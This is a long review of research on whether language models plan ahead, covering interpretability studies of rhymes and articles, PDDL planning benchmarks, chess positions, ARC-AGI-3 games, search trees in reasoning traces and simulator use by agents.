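They tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the models completed sentences like the one about financial records. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

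A second task made it less likely that the smaller models had simply failed to produce the right noun. The models read that there were five dogs and that four of them had left, and had to continue "Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but did not use it in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article, and it activated other features that favoured "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set these planning features to zero, the models got worse at producing "an". Multiplying the features by five corrected many sentences that the models had got wrong. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. When these smaller models failed, far fewer of their planning features were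 active than when they succeeded.

The interventions hardly affected sentences that needed "a". The models default to "a", so information about the noun matters mainly when the noun requires the rarer "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly because the two words are closely associated. When they boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so the planning features must work partly through others. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This is harder to rule out for the articles, but it fits "there is 1 dog" less well. The same test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful, which suggests that the ability does not extend to every kind of agreement.

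### Long lines and conflicting results

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen-3 models did much less of it. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the network to retrieve the final sound of the first line.

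Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered line and the original, and asked the model to finish each with the new rhyme. It did about equally well with both, so the earlier words in the altered line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than those in the original.

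The largest models sometimes planned a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features while a model continued a children's story, only a few of the outputs contained the corresponding word, adapted the surrounding text to it and made sense.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme and took the difference between the two averages. They added 1.5 times this difference at the end of a new first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

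Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. The researchers conclude that the models had written lines that led towards their rhymes, and that all models with at least 1 billion parameters plan in this way.

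The studies disagree partly because they use different standards for what counts as planning. A line can make its rhyme slightly easier to guess without the network having arranged the whole line around it. The steering results also have another possible explanation. The model has already read the sound at the end of the first line, so changing how the network represents that sound should change the later rhyme even if the network retrieves it only when writing the rhyming word. The altered words in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning, but they could also come from learned associations between one line's ending and the wording of the next.

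Ma and Rui address this problem in *Where's the Plan?* by using both probes and activation patching on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Their probes detected the future rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. Patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Together, the studies support forward planning of rhymes in some models, but backward planning over a whole line has strong support only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

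Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A network has to represent the target word and also learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs between choosing an article and writing a line of verse. They expect models to learn to plan one task at a time, starting with common tasks where planning reduces the training loss most. Teacher forcing may also slow this learning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, the correct "an" appears in the text anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model does have to continue from its mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more.

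The largest open model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so the results provide little direct evidence about today's strongest models. If the trend in the Qwen-3 family continues, those models should plan further ahead.

### Planning in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for testing for planning in any kind of text. It starts with the features that account for the model's next token and keeps those that also promote a particular later token. It then suppresses these features at the earlier position and lets the model continue. It counts the case as planning if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears.

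When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the word itself, so the model appeared to have improvised its rhyme.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. The researchers examined 60 short programming problems that it could solve. In one, its code had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. The model had to write a comma after the list's name, then an instruction to sort by element 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

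In another problem, the model used a formula containing the factor (n + 2). A feature for "2" was already active while the model read the question. Suppressing that feature made the model abandon the formula and write a simpler program that calls itself repeatedly and gives the wrong answer. The model improvised on other problems, and sometimes at other tokens within the same problem.

The test has a weakness in cases like the sorting problem. Once the model closes the bracket, it has nowhere to put the "1", so the fact that the later token disappears adds little evidence beyond the change in the next token. Nainani and colleagues do exclude cases where suppression produces nonsense or the later token already appears in the prompt.

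They also compared the model with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base version solved the problems that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that needed planning. It still showed some planning, so the later training seems to have refined an ability that pretraining had already produced.

### Plans that change as the text grows

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that a model may also start with a poor plan and improve it while writing. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from text the model would produce itself, so at first many continuations seem reasonable, and the model relies heavily on its general expectations. As its own text accumulates, the range of likely continuations narrows and the plan settles. The first tokens may therefore follow a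 plan that the model later drops.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. Yan and colleagues tried to predict later guesses from the models' activations. Their predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence grew. Late in the sequences, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

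This evidence comes from decoding, so it is open to the objection about "0, 2, 4, 6". The models always chose their most probable token, which can make long sequences regular and easy to predict even without a plan.

A second experiment measured the bias in the first step. The models were given 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked to continue the series. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the researchers then gave it 64 of its own numbers to continue, its first number averaged 9.4. Qwen showed a similar but much smaller change, which could have been due to chance. When the true average was −30, continuing from its own numbers moved Llama's first number slightly further from the right value. The account fits some of the results well, but a bias towards certain numbers could produce much the same pattern without any planning.

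A mistake in the first entry of a list of heights does little harm. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's maps, only the first step is hard, and a model that gets it wrong will follow the wrong path to the end. A reasoning model can avoid this by tracing the path backwards in its written working before it answers.

### From words to consequences

In these experiments, the models plan words, sounds and short pieces of code, usually only a few tokens ahead. A model that represents "accountant" before writing "an" has predicted its own text rather than what will happen to anyone's financial records.

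Code is more directly connected to real consequences because a program does something when it runs. In the sorting problem, the "1" determines whether the list comes out in the right order. But Nainani and colleagues showed only that the model had a later token ready, not that it had predicted what the finished program would do.

Likewise, in the smoky kitchen example, a model might represent the word "window" before it writes "open the" without representing what the wind will do to the papers.

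## Can language models solve planning problems they cannot have memorised?

In a planning puzzle, each action the model writes changes which actions are possible next, and a short program can check whether the whole sequence reaches the goal. Researchers can also generate so many new puzzles that no training text could contain all the answers, although a model may still have memorised a method for solving them.

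### A formal planning task

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the available actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. For "unstack C from A", these are:

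- Preconditions: C is on A, nothing is on C, and the hand is empty.
- Added facts: the hand is holding C, and nothing is on A.
- Deleted facts: all three preconditions.

As Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, define it, the state after an action is

s′ = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

The files therefore give the planner a complete world model, and its only job is to find a route to the goal.

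The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. A myopic agent might start by putting B on C, which achieves half of the goal in two actions. But A is then underneath the other two blocks, so the agent has to take the tower apart and needs ten actions in all.

A program called a validator starts from the initial facts and checks the plan one action at a time. It rejects a plan that begins "pick up A", because C is on A. If the preconditions hold at every step and the final state satisfies the goal, the plan is valid.

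Finding a plan is harder than checking one, because the number of states to search grows quickly. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the leading classical planners search. A heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the distance to the goal, ranks a list of the states found so far. The planner takes the most promising state, applies every possible action to it, adds the resulting states to the list, and repeats until one satisfies the goal.

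Blocksworld problems can also be solved without search, by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This always produces a valid plan, though often a longer one than necessary. A valid plan therefore doesn't prove that the system compared alternatives.

### The claim that language models can't plan

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. It solved almost none in the "Mystery" version, which keeps the same structure but gives the actions misleading names such as "attack" and "feast".

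Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in a 2024 position paper that language models cannot plan by themselves. They argued that the models retrieve and adapt text that resembles plans, and can't reliably check their own work. The researchers proposed pairing the models with external checkers, which they called LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, the checker reports any errors, and the model tries again. A plan that passes is correct even if the model guessed it.

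This was a fair description of the models of the time, since a classical planner solves such small problems almost instantly. But later in 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and about half of the Mystery ones, which cast doubt on the claim as one about language models in general.

Apple researchers renewed the dispute in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although their output limits allowed more.

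In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the test marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also argued that the longest Hanoi answers could not fit within the models' output limits. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Output limits explain only part of the result, because some models failed at around ten disks, where the 1,023 moves would have fitted. But the moves in Hanoi follow a simple rule, so a large puzzle mostly tests whether a model can apply that rule a thousand times without error, which is a different skill from choosing between possible futures.

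### 360 new tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised in 2026 to include newer models) provides the best evidence that the earlier verdict no longer holds for newer models. It tests them on 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

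Each model had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A validator checked every plan. Three classical planners ran on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

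| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small for a test with one attempt per task. A user who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any model. The difference between model generations is much larger. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, released about four months later, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump probably comes from GPT-5's training in reasoning.

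The results by domain give a better idea of what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best planner | Gemini, ordinary names | Gemini, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | 38 | 45 | 44 |

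In Spanner, an agent walks down a corridor to a gate, where it has to tighten some nuts. It can't turn back, and each spanner works only once. The simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way solves every task. General-purpose heuristics often don't capture this rule, and LAMA solved only 15 of the tasks. Sokoban has no such rule, and the planners did better than Gemini there. This suggests that Gemini is better at working out a strategy for a whole domain than at searching through a complicated set of possibilities.

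The reasoning traces point the same way. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the routine of putting everything on the table first.

### How Gemini saw through the random strings

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning can be inspected, and it shows that the model often worked out which domain it was facing from the structure alone, even with every name replaced. For example, it might notice that the rules described pushing objects around a grid and conclude that this was Sokoban. It regularly recognised the first four domains in the table above, but never the last four. In the domains it recognised, it could have drawn on strategies from its training data, so replacing the names did not fully rule out memorisation.

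Gemini solved seven fewer tasks when the domains were disguised, both in the four it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). Recognition therefore gave it no visible advantage, whereas if recall explained its success, it should have done much worse on the disguised domains it didn't recognise.

In the Spanner domain, Gemini produced valid plans for 44 of 45 tasks from rules written in random strings, so it had somehow taken into account that the agent couldn't go back for a spanner. It may have recognised the domain without writing that it had, but even then it could have recalled only a strategy, because the tasks were new.

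The smallest differences are probably due to chance. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and its older version did the same in Blocksworld. Chen and colleagues also found that language models writing programs to solve planning tasks sometimes did better with meaningless symbols.

Removing the names did reduce the number of tasks the models solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly fewer of the disguised tasks, even though it wrote far more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer, so those models relied much more on familiar words.

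### Cost, guarantees and shortest plans

The classical planners run on one processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

Language models also don't guarantee that a plan is valid, or that they will find a plan if one exists. Checking plans with the validator solves the first problem, so this part of Kambhampati's proposal remains good advice. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for the shortest plan, which is much harder to find. Classical planners can find the shortest plan and prove that it is the shortest.

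A cheaper approach is to have a language model write a planner once for each domain. In GenePlan, GPT-4o writes many small planning programs, a validator tests their plans, and the model combines and improves the best ones. The resulting programs averaged 0.91 on a score that rewards short plans and has a maximum of 1. The best classical planners averaged 0.93, and the model averaged 0.64 when asked to reason step by step. Murray and colleagues report that producing the programs cost $1.82 per domain, and that each new task then took about half a second. GPT-4o is from the generation that could hardly plan unaided, so this result is evidence for pairing models with checkers.

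### Chess positions that nobody has studied

A study of chess reaches a less favourable conclusion. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Less familiar positions, which came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
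- Random positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side scattered over the board.

The models had to name the strongest move. The chess engine Stockfish scored each answer by how much worse it made the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that scores less than 10 is as good as the engine's own choice, and one that scores more than 100 is a blunder. Illegal moves get the maximum score of 1,000.

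| Average loss | Familiar | Less familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | about 51 | about 493 | about 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | about 72 | 299 |

(The approximate figures follow from the percentage changes that the study reports.)

With little or no reasoning, the models played well only in familiar positions. In random positions, 52% of Gemini's moves and 72% of Claude's were illegal. When Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves, GPT-5's play in random positions was no better than picking legal moves at random.

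The researchers consider illegal moves the most reliable sign of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. The argument is good but imperfect, since pieces scattered at random may produce more checks, and a player in check has few legal moves. Also, almost half of the answers counted as illegal moves by Claude did not name a move in the proper notation, although the pattern was the same when the researchers read the moves from a second notation.

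The loss figures are harder to interpret because unfamiliar positions may also be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per move, never played an illegal move, but its average loss varied from 4 to 54 across the three sets. Random positions may also be unlike those Leela was trained on, so its results can't show how much of the variation comes from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity.

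Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in less familiar ones and 65% in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues describe an average loss of 299 as roughly a knight or bishop per move. That average probably combines good moves with very bad ones. The scores are spread almost as widely as the scale allows, as they would be if GPT-5 played well in most positions and came close to the maximum loss in about a quarter of them.

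The study suggests that written reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have memorised, because reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in familiar positions but by only 3.8% in random ones. This comparison is misleading because GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each random position. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play would have reduced it by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most in the random positions, where it reduced the loss by about 547 points, compared with 40 in familiar ones.

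### Games without instructions

PDDL files state the rules, and the rules of chess appear many times in a language model's training data. But an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, is not given the rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step, with no explanation of what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win.

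The agent therefore has to learn a world model before it can plan with one. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as they did. An agent that finds the solution only after hundreds of random moves scores badly.

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their training data covered. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores seemed consistent with this. The best model scored 0.51% in March, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July.

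By September, that was out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

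Scores have risen further since then. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best results with the standard harness in December were 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Memory accounts for much of the difference between the harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". So remembering what has already happened seems to matter more in these games than thinking longer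 before each move. People also remember their earlier moves, so the provider adapter gives a fairer comparison with human players.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote each game's rules in a compact shorthand, which it used to plan and to keep track of the state. That looks like model-based planning, although the notes alone can't show how much its choices depended on them.

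Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to look for a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. The higher figure includes a second attempt at any game that scored below 80. The model was probably already capable of learning the rules, but it needed a way to record, test and use them.

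Smaller systems can do something similar. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run offline on an open model, test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, and save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. They scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

The companies' models can't have memorised solutions to hidden games, but the public games have been available since March. Developers could have trained them on those games or on similar ones they built, so part of the improvement may come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

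### Rules, effort and unfamiliar problems

The planning and chess results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because the studies tested models differently. Corrêa and colleagues put the rules in the prompt, let the models reason at length and accepted any valid plan. Pleiss and colleagues relied on the models to remember the rules, tested most of them with as little reasoning as possible and compared each move with the best one available.

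Both studies tested GPT-5, and its results were fairly consistent. With reasoning, it could handle unfamiliar problems, but less reliably than familiar ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell much less when the names were removed, but nobody has reported how it plays random chess positions with full reasoning.

Reasoning models may have learned a general method of writing down a state, working out what an action does to it and checking the result, which would explain most of this evidence. Familiar patterns would save them steps and prevent mistakes. An unfamiliar problem would take more reasoning and lead to more errors, but a better model would make fewer errors at each step. With minimal reasoning, a model couldn't use the method and would have to rely on the patterns.

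If this is right, current models with full reasoning should play random chess positions much better than GPT-5 did, especially with the rules in the prompt. If reasoning is mostly retrieval, the gap between familiar and random positions should remain wide. To make the result easier to interpret, Pleiss and colleagues suggest giving the models a list of all the legal moves, which separates knowing the rules from choosing well. They also suggest using rare positions that could occur in a real game, matched with familiar ones for material and number of legal moves.

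Planning tests need new domains more than new tasks. Researchers could generate sets of rules that resemble no published puzzle, discard any whose puzzles a simple routine can solve, and ask the model for the shortest plan. A memorised strategy would help little, so a model that did well would almost certainly have compared alternatives.

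## Do language models act on the consequences they predict?

Reasoning models often write out what would happen if they made a certain move, how an opponent might reply, and what they could do next. Their choice may not depend on these predictions, even though the text looks like search. The network trained on the door diaries could predict the red room correctly and still write "door B", and Leela sometimes finds a winning chess move in its early layers and then plays another. To test whether a choice depends on a written prediction, researchers can check how well the prediction explains the choice, or remove the prediction and see whether the choice changes.

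### Search trees in written reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did both with the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is much less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves. Psychologists have also studied how people plan when playing it.

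The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models. Thirteen of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces. One model counts twice because it played at two reasoning settings. All but one of the 14 have publicly available weights.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered for itself, the second holds the replies it predicted from the opponent, and so on. A person independently converted 140 of the traces. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of cases, and the maximum depth matched in 98.6%.

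The average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves across models, counting each player's turn as one move. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game, and that experts look further. However, researchers inferred the human depths from people's choices, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only what the models wrote down. A model could also look ahead in its activations without writing anything about it.

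Models that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that played at two settings, built larger search trees and won more often at the higher setting. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted the win rate. Depth did not predict it once the researchers accounted for breadth. But breadth and depth tended to rise together, and there were only 14 models, so depth may still have helped a little.

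### Two ways to score the same tree

Chen and colleagues then asked which rule best predicted the models' moves from their trees. Suppose a trace mentions two possible moves, A and B, and two replies to each. A scoring function rates each position by counting both sides' unblocked twos, threes and fours, with a bonus for pieces near the centre. Higher scores are better for the player choosing the move.

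| First move | Score right after the move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The full-tree rule assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. This makes A worth −4 and B worth 0, so the rule favours B. The myopic rule ignores the replies, which makes A worth 3 and B worth 1, so it favours A. The researchers turned these values into predictions by making the probability of each move proportional to e^V, where V is the move's value. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it 2%.

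A third rule combines the two by giving the deeper positions a weight γ. In this example, A is worth 3 − 7γ and B is worth 1 − γ, so A scores higher only when γ is below one third.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable traces. When the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ in the mixed rule was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people playing the same game, the rule that used the tree did better.

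Even the myopic rule involves some foresight, because it scores the board that each move would produce. An opponent's unblocked three means the player could lose on the next turn, so the scoring function captures some later consequences without look-ahead. The models that gave more weight to such threats won more often.

The near-zero weights depend partly on the scoring function. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 more general features, the myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but γ was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them. At 0.44, the mixed rule would choose B in the example.

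The comparison may also be biased against the full-tree rule, because traces rarely follow every move to the same depth. Suppose a model follows move A through the opponent's reply but stops immediately after move B. The full-tree rule then compares a position in which the opponent has just moved with one in which the player has just moved, and the second will usually look better. So a model that examined its favourite move most closely would seem to ignore its own look-ahead. Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated choices and found that it could nearly always tell which of the two rules had produced them, but the language models may have followed neither rule.

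### Deleting parts of the reasoning

In the second experiment, which doesn't rely on a scoring function, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph in traces from three models by which first move it discussed and how far ahead its reasoning went. The researchers then deleted some of the paragraphs, returned the rest to the model that wrote them, and had it choose again without further reasoning.

| What the researchers deleted | Turns in which the move changed |
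|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| The final decision and the whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% |

The written reasoning therefore influenced the choice, but once the paragraphs about first moves were restored, restoring the look-ahead as well made almost no further difference. In 40% to 68% of turns, the models chose the same move even without any discussion of that move. Their opening survey of the board, or a judgement in their activations, was often enough to produce the same choice.

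Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper look-ahead has a negligible effect. I think the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move may still contain a verdict based on look-ahead, such as "this move is too risky". If the verdict remains, the model can follow it without the look-ahead that produced it. Deleting a long division but leaving the answer wouldn't show that the division was unnecessary. A stronger test would change one of the opponent's replies so that a good move now loses, delete everything after that reply, and let the model continue reasoning.

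If the models do ignore their look-ahead, the reason may be that they have trouble linking a value back through a long text to the move it concerns. Ignoring it could also be sensible, because a model that makes mistakes about the board after three or four moves would do better to choose the move it favored before looking ahead. Compounding errors also limit how far other world models can usefully look ahead.

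These results seem to conflict with language models' success on formal planning tasks, where a long plan works only if the model keeps track of what every action does. One difference is that a game player faces an opponent. A puzzle solver can follow one line of actions and correct it along the way, while a player has to reject an attractive move because of a reply that may never happen. The study also covers only one game, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

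### An exact simulator that rarely helps

Qian and colleagues ruled out inaccurate prediction as a cause of failure by giving nine models that handle both images and text an exact copy of the environment, where they could try actions before taking them for real. The tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, find a place in a building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban levels.

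| Model | Tasks in which it used the copy | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

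On average, only the two GPT-5 models did better with the copy, by a point or two. GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, where it rose from 6% to 14%.

The models simulated even less often when they answered questions about images. Here the simulator was a video generator that drew the scene a model described. Five of the nine models used it in under 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Avoiding it may have been reasonable, since the generated images sometimes contained errors and the models that frequently used the generator were no more accurate overall.

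In the tasks with an exact copy, Qian and colleagues also tried requiring the models to simulate each action before taking it. Average success fell on every task. The set-up may explain some of the drop, because each simulated action appears to use up one of the agent's limited steps.

The researchers trace the failures to three decisions. In the smoky kitchen, the robot first has to recognise that opening the window is worth simulating. It then has to read the result correctly, noticing the papers in the spill as well as the clearer air. Finally, it has to use the result by moving the papers before it opens the window. In the experiments, agents ran unnecessary simulations and skipped ones they needed. They also asked vague questions and misread the answers. Many then kept replanning the same step without making progress.

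Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured. This is foresight but not planning, because they had no second outcome to compare with the first. In AlphaZero, a search program decides which moves to examine, but the language models had to decide for themselves which actions to simulate. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should propose several actions and simulate each one.

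The study did not include Claude or Gemini, and its newest model was GPT-5. Newer models may use a simulator better, especially when software guides them, as the Schema harness guided GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

### Adding look-ahead to an agent

Other researchers build look-ahead into the procedure, so the agent doesn't have to decide everything for itself. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Predictive-Decoding, which is based on model predictive control. The paper first measures how often a model misses a better answer because it commits to one step at a time.

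Suppose a model gives step A a probability of 0.6 and step B 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B, so the complete answers have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A model that always takes the most likely next step starts with A and misses the more probable answer. The gap between the two probabilities is 0.18. Ma and colleagues found a gap of more than 0.01 in 63% of Llama-3-8B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, including 76.5% of wrong answers and 57.3% of correct ones.

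Predictive-Decoding samples several short continuations of each possible step and gives more weight to steps whose continuations have a high probability. Ma and colleagues report that it improved results by 7.2% on the mathematics problems and 25.3% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The method compares possible futures, but it rates them by how likely the model is to write them. In the smoky kitchen, it might still give more weight to opening the window, because most such stories continue that way.

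Mingkai Deng and colleagues introduced the Simulative Reasoning Architecture (SiRA) in 2025. One part of the system proposes actions, a language model predicts the web page that would follow each one, and another part rates the predicted outcomes by their progress towards the goal. In a test of searching for flights online, SiRA answered 32.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.4% when it planned without simulating outcomes.

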